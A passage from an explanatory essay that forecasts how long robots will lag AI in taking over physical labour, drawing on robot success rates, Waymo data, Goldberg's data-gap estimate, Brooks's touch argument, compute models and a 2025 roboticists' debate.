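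A faster loop could therefore bring both thresholds forward and still lengthen the physical lag. Let M and P be the years of research left for the mental and physical thresholds at today's pace, and m and p the factors by which AI speeds up each. If robots also need F years of trials that research can't shorten, then

physical lag = P ÷ p + F − M ÷ m.

Suppose M is 8 years, P is 10 and F is 6. With no speed-up, machines pass the mental threshold in 8 years and the physical one in 16, a lag of 8 years. If AI doubles the speed of all research, the lag falls to 7 years. But if it makes research on mental tasks four times faster and robotics research only 1.5 times faster, machines pass the mental threshold in 2 years and the physical one in about 13, and the lag grows to nearly 11. The uneven speed-up seems more likely at first, because robotics depends more heavily on physical experiments.

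The lag is much shorter in the *AI 2027* scenario, where AI research takes off in 2027 and robots begin to build more robots in 2028. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue more broadly in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Robotics would presumably share in that progress, since a huge number of AI systems doing research could redesign the trials, choose the most informative ones and run many at once. F in the formula would then shrink too.

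In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth of this kind can last. He argues that good ideas get harder to find and that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process, however fast the rest becomes. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained acceleration a strong assumption. His objection applies more strongly to robots than to software. A company can test a new version of a program on a million cases in a day, but a robot meant to work safely in homes for years must first spend a lot of time in them.

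## What physical work can robots do now?

Robots already do much physical work, but engineers have simplified nearly all of it in advance. Fixed industrial robots repeat one programmed job. Driverless vehicles can handle unpredictable streets, but they can only drive. General-purpose robots, which run on robot foundation models, could in principle learn almost any manual task, though very few do paid work yet. Reaching the 80% threshold for physical labour depends mainly on these robots.

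### Factory arms and warehouse carts

Factories worldwide had about 5.08 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2025, according to a trade body's yearly count cited in DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*. That is more than double the total seven years earlier, and China accounts for 59% of the robots installed in factories in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark* reports that 59% of all new robots move materials or load and unload other machines, and 16% weld or solder.

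A typical welding robot moves its arm through the same points hundreds of times a shift, while a clamp holds each car body in the same position. The robot is faster and more consistent than any human welder. But if the body sits five centimetres to the left, a robot without extra sensors will miss the joint. Such robots therefore pay off mainly in factories that make the same product all day. Turkish factories have 52 robots for every 10,000 workers overall, but 374 in the car industry.

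Businesses also buy robots that move around. Sales of professional service robots rose 24% in 2025 to almost 250,000, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). About 117,500 of them carry goods, and many of the rest guide visitors or clean floors. These jobs mostly require the robot to roll around a building without hitting anyone.

### Driverless cars

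Waymo's driverless taxis are the best example so far of machines doing a whole physical job among the public. According to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026), they completed 15 million trips in 2025, three times as many as the year before, and the company now operates in 15 American cities. California publishes more detailed figures, and Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier.

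Waymo still drives only in areas it has prepared for, and it stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026. Its remote staff helped cars 161,824 times in California between July and September, or about 4 times per 100 rides. The cars had 201 collisions in those months, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in seven quarters. That figure includes even the lightest contact, which human drivers seldom report, so it is hard to compare with their collision rate.

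Waymo also has not shown that it can do the work at a competitive cost. The Alphabet division that includes it lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million, although that loss includes other experimental businesses and the cost of expansion. Drivers also do more than drive; a courier, for example, has to find the right door and carry the parcel to it.

### How a robot foundation model works

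A robot foundation model takes in camera images, an instruction such as "put the shirt in the basket" and usually the current position of the robot's joints. From these it computes a short sequence of movements, often lasting about a second:

(a₁, a₂, …, aₕ) = f(images, instruction, joint positions)

Each a is a command to the motors, and f is the trained network, which engineers call a vision-language-action model. The robot carries out the movements, its cameras take new images, and the model computes the next sequence. If the shirt slips to the floor, it appears there in the new images and the robot can reach down for it, even though no programmer wrote a rule for dropped shirts.

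Many of these models start from a language model. One example is π0.7, from the San Francisco start-up Physical Intelligence (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026), which joins two networks. One is an open Google language model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The other has 860 million parameters and generates the movements, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The language model supplies some general knowledge, such as what a basket is and what people put in one.

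A chore like tidying a room takes many such sequences, so Google DeepMind uses a separate model to plan the steps and check on progress. A robot that loses track of where it is in a task may repeat or skip a step. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports that the model's July 2026 version was right 57.4% of the time when judging which fifth of a task the robot had reached, compared with 20% for random guessing. It was much better at spotting when an action should end (91.3%).

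Most training begins with teleoperation. A person steers the robot's arms from a distance while a computer records the images and movements, and a model learns to predict the person's next movement. Companies add data from other robots, from recordings of people, and from the robot's own attempts. Physical Intelligence found that simply mixing these sources gave poor results, and that the model generalised better when each example included more varied context about what the robot was doing.

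Simulation can produce more training data from a small amount of real data. Google DeepMind's language model, Gemini 4 Argon, turns one filmed scene into thousands of simulated trials, which engineers combine with real demonstrations, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). Google DeepMind also used 5,000 hours of touch data so that robots could share what they had learned about handling objects. Robots can also improve through practice, using the same reinforcement learning as language models.

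### Success rates in the laboratory

Google DeepMind published unusually detailed results for Gemini Robotics 2, its July 2026 model. The table gives the success rates that Innovation Post reports. Apollo is a humanoid robot made by the American company Apptronik, and the Franka Duo is a pair of robot arms with two-fingered grippers.

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Franka Duo, grippers | Insert a part precisely | 89.6% |
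| Franka Duo, grippers | Sort different tools into sets | 78.9% |
| Franka Duo, grippers | Pick up and place objects | 74.2% |
| Apollo, whole body | Pick up objects from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo, whole body | Pick up objects from a table | 68.4% |
| Apollo, whole body | Pick up objects from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo, five-fingered hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Apollo, five-fingered hands | Close a rubbish bag | 44% |
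| Apollo, five-fingered hands | Seal a zip-lock bag | 40% |
| Apollo, five-fingered hands | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo, five-fingered hands | Use a dustpan | 32% |

An adult would succeed at nearly all of these nearly every time. The light bulb results show how much a small change in the task can matter. A robot can unscrew a bulb even with a sloppy grip, but to screw one in it must keep the bulb straight while turning it, as eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* points out. Google DeepMind wrote that manipulation with several fingers "remains challenging". It also said that its robots' whole-body movements needed to become faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026).

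The next model came 15 weeks later. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable model for turning images and instructions into actions. In laboratory tests on more than 200 tasks, such as tying a bow and using a pipette, it succeeded 30% to 100% more often than earlier versions and worked 20% to 30% faster. If success on the zip-lock bag task improved by as much, it would rise from 40% to between 52% and 80%.

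That would be very fast progress. In log-odds, the unit Mertens and colleagues used for AI's text-based tasks, even the smaller gain equals more than a year of improvement on those tasks. But Google DeepMind chose the tasks and ran the tests for the robots, and going from 40% to 80% is usually easier than from 96% to 99.9%.

Robots' legs have improved much more than their hands. Boston Dynamics, an American robot maker, showed its humanoid Atlas doing a backflip in 2017, and humanoids ran and boxed at China's robot games in August 2026. Walking and running no longer limit these machines in controlled conditions. Atlas still isn't in large-scale use, according to DCNews, because employers have little need for acrobatics. Most manual jobs require picking up, fitting, folding or fastening many different objects, and robot hands are hard to build, control and equip with a sense of touch.

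### Places and tasks the robot has not seen

A robot trained in one kitchen may fail in another where the drawers stick or the sponge is a different colour. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5 in homes it had not been trained in. It succeeded at 50% to 80% of tasks such as cleaning a kitchen, according to TBPN Digest's *Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot can clean a home it has never seen* (2025). Earlier methods had scored close to zero without training data from the same home. The company's founders wanted a success rate of 98% to 99% before selling robots to households.

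A year later, π0.7 folded shirts successfully 80% of the time on a type of robot for which it had no folding data. The Decoder also reports doubts about how new such tasks are to the model, because its training set is so large that very similar examples are hard to rule out.

The way a task is explained to a robot can greatly affect how often it succeeds. Lucy Shi, a Physical Intelligence researcher, said that a robot's early attempts to use an air fryer worked 5% of the time, and that half an hour spent improving the explanation raised this to 95%, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. This is encouraging for employers, who could correct a robot by talking to it instead of collecting new data. Published success rates also depend partly on how long the researchers spent on the wording.

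According to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026), the same model can't make toast on a single command, and someone has to guide it through the steps. A household robot that needs that much attention would save a family very little time.

### Trials at work

Google DeepMind, Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2 robots took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into trays in the order each car needed. They succeeded 96% of the time, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). Apptronik's chief executive said that after a few weeks of additional training, the robots performed almost as well in the factory as in the laboratory.

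If the 96% refers to single parts, a tray of ten would be entirely correct only about two-thirds of the time (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66), unless the robot fixed its mistakes. It did refill gaps by itself, so the real result may be better. Kanishka Rao, a director at Google DeepMind, said the last 4% would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Carolina Parada, who heads its robotics work, said developers have to choose between very high accuracy at particular jobs and the ability to do many. No robot yet combines the reliability of the factory result with the range of tasks in the laboratory results.

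Figure, a Californian company, ran the best-known humanoid trial at BMW's plant in South Carolina. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours and helped build over 30,000 cars. Their only job was to take parts from a rack and place them where conventional robots could weld them, at an average of about 72 parts an hour. Figure has also had its robots sort packages for days at a stretch, but a human worker beat them in a contest in May 2026.

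A robot that loses such a contest can still sort more packages in a day. At 70% of a person's speed for 20 hours a day, it sorts 1.75 times as many as someone on an eight-hour shift. Whether it outperforms the person therefore depends on whether one counts packages per hour or per day. An employer would probably care more about the cost of each correctly sorted package.

Physical Intelligence has tried its models with several smaller firms. A laundry robot worked without human help 92% of the time, and a warehouse robot packed 165 items an hour, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). One of the firms told Physical Intelligence that the newer model reduced fatigue among its remote intervention team, which suggests that people were still stepping in when robots got stuck.

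At 92% autonomy, one helper could in principle look after about 12 robots, since each needs help 8% of the time. In practice, robots don't wait their turn to fail. If ten robots run into trouble independently, two or more will need help at the same moment about 19% of the time:

1 − 0.92¹⁰ − 10 × 0.08 × 0.92⁹ ≈ 0.19.

Even so, ten robots supervised by one person would replace a lot of labour if they worked at a reasonable speed on tasks where a short delay does no harm, which include folding shirts but not lifting a patient.

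Robots are being tried in more kinds of work. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) described partners in cooking, farming and manufacturing, and a wheel loader in Utah that fills dump trucks with nobody in the cab. After four days of work with the company's model, one robot maker had trained its machine to smooth the edges of metal parts. Some partners had trouble with their network connections, which is a weakness when the model runs in a distant data centre. The company had no revenue yet, according to *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026).

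Businesses bought only about 7,000 humanoids for industrial and professional use in 2025. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports that many of them did no productive work, because the buyers were research institutions or companies collecting training data. Carmakers were testing a few robots per plant, or a few dozen at most. A 2026 study by the consultancy Capgemini found that only a small share of firms used humanoids at scale. Low sales don't prove that the robots can't do the work, since price and safety rules also put buyers off. But the International Federation of Robotics says most current uses are specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely, which is a limit on capability.

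### Is there a time horizon for robots?

General-purpose robotics has no widely accepted standard measure of progress like METR's time horizon for software. Laboratories mostly compare a new model with their own previous one, on tasks they have chosen. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes, which gives some idea of the length of tasks robots now attempt. This figure is not directly comparable with METR's, because it measures how long the robot works, whereas METR measures how long a skilled person would take.

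For driverless cars, one can build a rough equivalent from Hubbard's figures. Waymo's cars in California needed remote help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. If those occasions come at random, the probability of driving d miles without help is

P = e^(−0.0049 × d).

This falls to 80% at about 46 miles and to 50% at about 141 miles, or 2.3 and 7 hours of driving at an average of 20 miles an hour. The rate of remote help was the same in the second and third quarters of 2026, so by this measure the horizon didn't grow. On software tasks, it has recently doubled about every four months.

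The comparison makes Waymo look worse than it should. Its cars returned to freeways during the third quarter and drove many more miles without passengers, so the kind of driving changed. Asking for help can also be the safe choice, and most rides need none. More fundamentally, the calculation measures how long a car can keep doing the same kind of task, whereas METR's horizon measures the difficulty of a single task.

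The same reasoning gives a much shorter horizon for the Mercedes trial. If 96% is the success rate for each part, a robot has about an 80% chance of placing five parts in a row correctly. Even at a minute per part, that is five minutes of work. The robot would also make a mistake about once every 25 parts, often enough to draw complaints about a human worker.

### How much physical labour could machines do today?

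McKinsey's figures imply that machines could do 37% of physical labour in late 2025. That is too high as an estimate of the share they could do better than people, because McKinsey didn't apply that test. Most of what the five million industrial robots do was no longer human work by 2025, so they add less to the share than their number might suggest.

A rough estimate can start from 100 hours of physical labour in a rich country. The hours and success rates in this table are judgements.

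| Kind of work | Hours | Share at which machines outperform people |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 8 | 30–70% |
| Repetitive work in orderly places, such as factories and warehouses | 27 | 25–50% |
| Everything else, including care, building, repairs, cooking and cleaning | 65 | 2–10% |

The total is between 10 and 26 hours, and about 15 is a reasonable middle value. The low end for driving reflects how much of the work involves bad weather, unmapped roads or carrying things to a door. The range for orderly work is wide because an engineer can often design a machine that beats people at one job, but would have to do so separately for thousands of jobs. The total is probably below 5 hours if we count only what existing general-purpose robots can do better than people.

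The last row affects the total most, because every ten percentage points there add 6.5 hours. The evidence for that row is mostly success rates that companies measured on tasks they chose themselves. The total is likely to be lower in poorer countries, where more people work on small farms and building sites and little is orderly. Even if machines outperformed people in all 35 hours of driving and orderly work, they would also have to outperform them in more than 45 of the 65 hours in the last row to pass the 80% threshold.

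## Why does physical labour lag, and for how long?

Much of the work that robots still do badly, such as cooking, tidying and helping a frail person out of a chair, is work that an ordinary adult does without much thought. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, the roboticist who described it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. *Embodied intelligence in 2026*, a guide for software engineers, paraphrases him as saying that it is fairly easy to make computers do well on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

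Moravec attributed the lag to evolution. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has kept improving the parts of the brain that do it. People now do these things so well that they don't notice how much computation is involved. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and people are still so poor at it that a machine can overtake them without being especially good.

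### Legs first, hands later

Progress since 2023 mostly supports Moravec. AI researchers surveyed that year expected robots to wire houses before AI could prove theorems publishable in top journals. AI proved such theorems first, including the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician working with Claude proved in November 2026. No robot is close to wiring a house by itself.

Running is a clear exception. In April 2026 a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record (Asfour, *Humanoid Robots*, 2026). The winning robot a year earlier took 2 hours 40 minutes. Another humanoid ran 100 metres in under nine seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58 (Walia, *China is exploring humanoid robots for war*, 2026). At the half-marathon pace, a robot would cover five kilometres in about 12 minutes, which no person has ever done. The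 researchers surveyed in 2016 did not expect a robot to win a race of that length until 2028. Of the three robot tasks in that survey, running, which needs only legs, has in effect come early, while the two that need hands, folding laundry and assembling LEGO, came late.

Even walking is less reliable away from a racecourse. Quanta Magazine's *Why do humanoid robots still struggle with the small stuff* (2026) asked Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics and Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, whether their companies' best humanoids could handle any stairs or doorway. Hurst answered "Not reliably", and Kuindersma didn't think the problem was totally solved.

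These results fit Moravec's observation better than they fit his explanation. If skills that evolved earlier were harder for machines, running should have been harder than using tools, because animals had legs long before any had hands that could grip a tool. A better predictor may be how easily a machine can practise. Engineers can simulate a running robot well enough for it to learn from millions of virtual falls, but they can't yet simulate fingers closing a zip-lock bag nearly as well.

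The paradox also doesn't predict how long the lag will last, and examples of what robots can't do go out of date quickly. In September 2025 Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that no robot could change a light bulb. By July 2026, Google DeepMind's robot could usually unscrew one and sometimes screw one in.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg is also responsible for the best-known attempt to put a number on the problem. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, an editorial for the journal *Science Robotics*, compares the data that trained language models with the data available to train robots. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the words and images behind a large model, an estimate he takes from Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. The largest set of robot data anyone had reported, which pairs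 video with the exact movements of the motors, held about one year of activity and had taken a little under a year to collect. The wait for an equally large set is then

100,000 years of data ÷ 1 year of data per year = 100,000 years.

The reading figure is easy to check. Someone who reads 240 words a minute, day and night, gets through about 126 million words a year, or 12.6 trillion in 100,000 years. Meta's Llama 3, a 2024 language model, was trained on roughly 11 trillion words.

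Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years shows how long robots would take if nothing changed, and he doesn't believe they will take that long. The calculation assumes that an hour of robot data is worth the same as an hour of reading, and it ignores what the robot's language model already knows. It also uses a very large language model's training data as the benchmark, although OpenAI's GPT-3 could write passable prose in 2020 after training on about 1,800 years' worth of reading. Some of the assumptions may instead make the estimate too low. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg said that physical skills are more complex than language and will probably need much more data.

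The estimate depends most on the assumption that data is collected at a constant rate. If collectors add one year of data in the first year and double the amount they add each year after that, the total after n years is 2ⁿ − 1 years of data, which reaches 100,000 in about 17 years. If they triple the amount instead, they reach 100,000 in about 11 years. With doubling, they would reach GPT-3's 1,800 years of data in about 11 years.

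AI companies could afford to collect 100,000 years of robot data. Most robot data comes from teleoperation, and Goldberg points out that eight hours of this tedious work produces only eight hours of data. At $20 an hour, operators' wages for the full 876 million hours would come to about $17.5 billion, far less than AI companies spend on data centres. The robots would cost extra. Variety is probably a bigger obstacle than wages, because much of the data would be useless if it showed the same towel on the same table.

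Simulation is a cheaper source of training data than teleoperation, and it works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. Goldberg argues that it is unreliable for handling objects, because the result depends on tiny changes in friction, shape and contact that nobody can measure or model accurately. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Google DeepMind partly gets round this problem by mixing thousands of simulated trials with real demonstrations. Engineers can also vary the simulated friction at random, so that the robot learns to cope with a range of conditions. This should help more with coarse tasks, such as lifting boxes, than with precise ones, such as threading needles.

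YouTube holds only about 35,000 years of videos of people by Goldberg's count, and most don't show manual work. Video is also flat, so footage of someone chopping an onion doesn't record the exact path of each finger in three dimensions. Goldberg doesn't expect software to recover that path accurately in the foreseeable future. Robot companies train on recordings of people anyway, and even a rough idea of how to chop an onion is useful to a robot that can then practise.

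Goldberg's own solution is to put robots to work and record what they do. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that sorted more than 100 million packages. Waymo's fleet is much larger. If its average trip lasts 15 minutes, the 15 million trips it completed in 2025 produced about 430 years of driving data. Fleets can therefore collect data hundreds of times faster than the rate in Goldberg's calculation, but only about the jobs their robots already do.

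Goldberg recommends combining machine learning with traditional engineering, such as geometry and explicit models of physics, to make robots good enough to earn money. He hopes these robots will then learn related skills, as Ambi's did when they went from sorting packages to stacking them. He has a commercial interest in this approach, and other leading roboticists have more faith in data alone. *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics, data, and computing* (Hernández Dalas, 2025) reports that Daniela Rus argued that clean physical models stop working once a robot leaves a controlled environment. If she is right, engineering can get robots into warehouses but few kitchens, so the data from kitchens will come late.

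The most hopeful reply to Goldberg is that robots may not need 100,000 years of data. A 20-year-old has been awake for about 13 years and can cook, drive and use tools. Moravec would answer that evolution gave the 20-year-old a huge head start, but robots now get a smaller one from language models. Physical Intelligence's model already managed at least half of its tasks in unfamiliar homes in 2025, when the largest robot dataset held about a year of activity. Nobody knows how much more data it would take to make such a robot reliable enough to sell. Reliability tends to take a lot of data because a robot learns about rare problems only by encountering them.

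Taken together, these replies suggest that the data gap, though absurdly large as a number, means a delay of perhaps ten to twenty years. The delay would be shorter if robots became useful enough to pay for their own data collection, and longer if they had to learn each new kind of work almost from scratch.

### Can a robot learn dexterity without touch?

More data won't help if it is the wrong kind. Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that these robots won't become dexterous even if companies spend many billions of dollars on training them. According to a Gulf Today column about his views, a human hand has thousands of nerve endings of many types, while most robot arms end in pincers or suction cups. People rely on those nerve endings for tasks such as buttoning a coat, which is hard to do with numb fingers.

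*Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* disagrees with Brooks overall but takes this point seriously. Companies plan to record millions of hours of teleoperation, but in many cases they aren't recording force or touch. A robot trained on such data can copy how a hand moved without learning how hard it pressed.

Brooks's argument also explains why so many demonstrations involve laundry. Benjie Holson, who works at Brooks's current company, says that folding clothes takes a good amount of precision but not too much. A robot can handle cloth with a clumsy grip, the movements repeat, and mistakes don't hurt anyone. Folding shirts successfully is therefore weak evidence that a robot could wire a socket or wash a patient.

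Surgery provides the best counterexample. For more than two decades, surgeons have stitched tissue through remote-controlled robots, most of which gave them no sense of touch. They judged how hard they were pulling by watching the thread tighten and the tissue stretch. More generally, if a person can do a job by controlling a robot through cameras alone, the cameras must supply enough information to do it. Brooks could reply that surgeons have had a lifetime of touching things and can imagine how a stretched thread feels, whereas a robot trained only on pictures can't. That is plausible, but it concerns how robots learn, so a moderate amount of touch data during training might solve the problem, even if the finished robot worked mainly by sight.

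Google DeepMind's results from July 2026 partly support both sides. Its robot did well at unscrewing a light bulb, which is unexpected given Brooks's argument, but poorly at sealing bags, using a dustpan and screwing a bulb in, where small changes in pressure matter more. The company's 5,000 hours of touch data amount to about seven months of continuous activity, which is tiny by Goldberg's standard but not negligible.

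Whether robots can pass the 80% threshold without fine touch depends on how much physical labour needs it. Mopping, digging, carrying and painting a wall need little. Robots could pass without it if it is essential for 15% of the hours spent on physical labour, but not if it is essential for 40%. No good estimate of this share exists, but it could easily be above 20%, because nursing, electrical work, cooking and garment-making all need fine touch for part of the day.

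Brooks is less pessimistic about robots in general than headlines about him suggest. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), he calls the idea of humans and humanoids sharing homes within decades "pure fantasy thinking" and thinks investors in humanoids are wasting their money. But he also expects that in fifteen years there will be plenty of robots that people call humanoid, although they will look like neither today's machines nor people.

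### Is computing power the limit?

A different way to estimate the lag starts from computing power, as in the illustrative economy of *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*. If machines need K times the world's computing power in the starting year to take over a kind of work, and computing power grows at a continuous rate g, the wait is

t = ln K ÷ g.

In the paper's example, g is 0.2, or about 22% a year. Mental work needs 10 times the starting level and physical work 100 million times, so the waits are

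mental: ln(10) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 11.5 years
physical: ln(100,000,000) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 92 years.

The growth rate looks far too low for the 2020s, when the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If the world's total computing power also quadrupled every year, g would be ln 4, or about 1.39. Mental work would then cross the line after 1.7 years. Such growth couldn't last for decades, but physical work would cross the line after 13 years of it.

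The lag between the two dates depends only on the growth rate and on how many times more computation physical work needs than mental work. The paper cites estimates of 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations a second for mental tasks and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for physical ones, so the ratio could be anywhere from about a hundred to ten million. The example uses the top of this range.

| Computation for physical work, relative to mental | Lag if computing power grows 22% a year | Lag if it doubles yearly | Lag if it quadruples yearly |
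|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 23 years | 7 years | 3 years |
| 10,000 times | 46 years | 13 years | 7 years |
| 10 million times | 81 years | 23 years | 12 years |

The example's dates are even less reliable than its lag, because the paper's units are inconsistent. The introduction puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² operations per second, but the example uses 10²² per year, which is about 32 million times less. With the per-second figure, the world could already have done all the example's mental work in 2025, and the physical work would follow within six years, even at 22% growth. The example also covers the work of only about 500,000 people. For a billion workers, the physical date would be 38 years later.

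More fundamentally, robots don't seem to lack computing power. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, far fewer than leading language models and few enough to fit on one good graphics processor. It can fold a shirt, which a model of that size could hardly do if physical work really took ten million times as much computation. Bigger models might do better, but companies can't train them well without more robot data. Computing power may still help indirectly, by running simulations or AI that designs better training methods.

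Robot bodies improve much more slowly than chips. A robot arm has to be strong enough to lift a sack of cement however good its software is, which limits how small and cheap it can become. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks as saying that today's machines are perhaps four times as large as they need to be for the objects they lift, so their price might eventually fall by a factor of four. Computing power can grow fourfold in a single year.

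The paper also covers the case where machines can never do some physical tasks, however much computing power is available. If even one of those tasks is essential to the economy, the people who do it keep a lasting share of national income. That matters for wages, but it wouldn't stop machines from passing an 80% threshold, since the impossible tasks could all fall within the remaining 20%.

### The vote in Hangzhou

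Robot researchers voted on a related question in October 2025, at the IROS conference in Hangzhou, China. The programme printed in Robohub's *What's coming up at #IROS2025?* (2025) gave the motion as "Humanoids Will Soon Replace Most Human Workers: True or False?" Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* later said the debate was about 2050, and Asfour, who was on the panel, defined "soon" as "by 2050" in a talk the following year. These accounts are compatible with the programme if the panel defined the word before the vote, but some of the audience may have had a nearer date in mind.

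About 80% of some 3,000 people voted no before the debate, and about 90% did after it. Many of the voters were probably at the start of their careers, since more than half of the conference's 8,004 registered participants were students (Han, Guo and Wang, 2026, *Advancing the Human–Robot Frontiers Through Global Collaboration*).

In a later talk, Asfour says he expects robots to work in warehouses, factories and elder care by 2035, in shops, hotels and delivery by 2045, and in construction, maintenance and healthcare by 2050. He argues that motors, sensors and AI are all improving, that companies have begun mass-producing robots, and that ageing societies will be short of workers. Buildings and tools are designed for human bodies, which favours humanoid robots. He also points out that humanoids that do backflips came 25 years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion.

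Asfour says 2050 is achievable on the condition that researchers solve manipulation, safety, robustness to uncertainty and the design of a robot's mind. These problems cover most of what the sceptics say is missing. Elder care is also an odd inclusion alongside warehouses in the first group of orderly workplaces, because lifting a frightened person out of bed is highly unpredictable work.

Gestión's *¿Pueden los robots humanoides reemplazar a los humanos para 2050?* reports that the opponents argued that humanoids are expensive and lack people's social skills and adaptability. One panellist said that humanoids would cost more than human workers, particularly in China. Others expected robots to work alongside people and create jobs. Most of the experts agreed that matching human hands at fine work would take a lot more research.

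The argument that seems to have changed the most minds was about employment rather than what robots can do. Andra Keay, who heads the industry group Silicon Valley Robotics, pointed out that American unemployment has stayed roughly constant over a century of inventions, including cars, computers and mobile phones. Goldberg, who moderated the debate, credits this argument in particular for the shift from 80% to 90%. But unemployment can stay low while machines take over most of the work people used to do, as happened on farms. Keay is not pessimistic about the technology. ICRA's *Impact and Financial Return on Humanoid Investment* (2026), the description of a panel she joined, projects a $1 trillion market for humanoids by 2035.

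A voter could therefore expect machines to outperform people at 80% of physical labour by 2045 and still vote no. She might think that employers will be slow to use the machines, that the workers will find other jobs, or that the machines won't look like people. "Most human workers" also includes accountants and programmers, whom software could replace without robots.

A serious objection to humanoid robots is that other shapes suit some jobs better. Key (2026) describes driverless forklifts that shelve boxes of beer at a brewery in Adelaide. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, robots on tracks drove through rubble that nothing on two legs could have crossed. Brett Adcock, the head of the humanoid maker Figure, replies that one general machine is better than millions of specialised designs. The International Federation of Robotics' *Humanoid Robots* predicts that humanoids will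 add to the existing types rather than replace them. Both humanoids and specialised machines count towards the physical threshold.

The vote also doesn't give a probability, since everyone in the hall would have voted no even if they had all put the chance at 40%. It does show that people who work with robots don't share the investors' confidence. Nautilus asked Goldberg whether roboticists might share a blind spot, and he said no, because they know the machines' limits first-hand. That knowledge is excellent evidence about 2025 but much weaker evidence about 2050. AI specialists also knew the limits of their systems in 2022, just before ChatGPT was released.

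### How long is the lag?

Few of these forecasters state a physical lag directly, but subtracting an assumed date for mental labour from their dates for robots gives one. The table uses 2033 for mental labour, which is in the middle of the range that present trends suggest.

| Basis | Physical lag | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Oesterle, Yampolskiy | About 5 years | AI that has mastered mental work soon solves robotics |
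| Data gap, with collection doubling yearly from 2025 | About 9 years | Robots need as much data as a large language model, and its variety grows with its volume |
| Compute model, with computing power quadrupling yearly | 12 years | Physical work needs ten million times as much computation |
| Asfour | 12–17 years | Researchers solve manipulation and safety on schedule |
| Brooks | 12 years at the very least | Dexterity needs touch data that companies are not collecting |
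| Compute model, original figures | 81 years | The same ratio, with computing power growing only 22% a year |

The row for Brooks is based on reading "within decades" as at least 20 years from 2025, though he may well have meant longer. Goldberg gives no date, but in September 2025 he ruled out humanoid surgeons and butlers for the next ten years, and he expects people to keep doing skilled trades for a very long time.

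A lag of five years looks too short. Even if AI did all the robotics research, someone would still have to collect data from kitchens, hospitals and building sites, and spend years testing whether the machines were safe and durable. The 81-year estimate depends on a growth rate that the world has already exceeded and on a measure that probably isn't the main constraint. Ten to fifteen years seems most likely, because it allows time for robots to spread from orderly workplaces into messy ones without requiring a breakthrough in the next few years. The lag could be 25 years or more if Brooks is right that touch is essential and if companies are slow to collect data on it.

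The lag can also shrink if mental labour takes longer to automate. For example, if AI turns out to be poor at managing and persuading, and so passes the mental threshold only in 2042, robots that pass the physical threshold in 2046 will be four years behind.

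## How fast could enough robots be built?

The physical lag doesn't include time for mass production, because a few robots in a laboratory are enough to show capability. But factories would have to build hundreds of millions of robots before machines could actually do 80% of the world's physical labour. Robots also get cheaper as factories make more of them, which affects whether they can compete on cost.

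### How many robots would it take?

Suppose 1.6 billion people do physical work for 2,000 hours a year each. To do 80% of it, machines would have to take over

0.8 × 1.6 billion × 2,000 = 2.56 trillion hours a year.

A robot that works at human speed for 5,000 hours a year does the work of 2.5 people, so this takes about 510 million robots. If each lasts eight years, factories have to make about 64 million a year to keep the fleet at that size.

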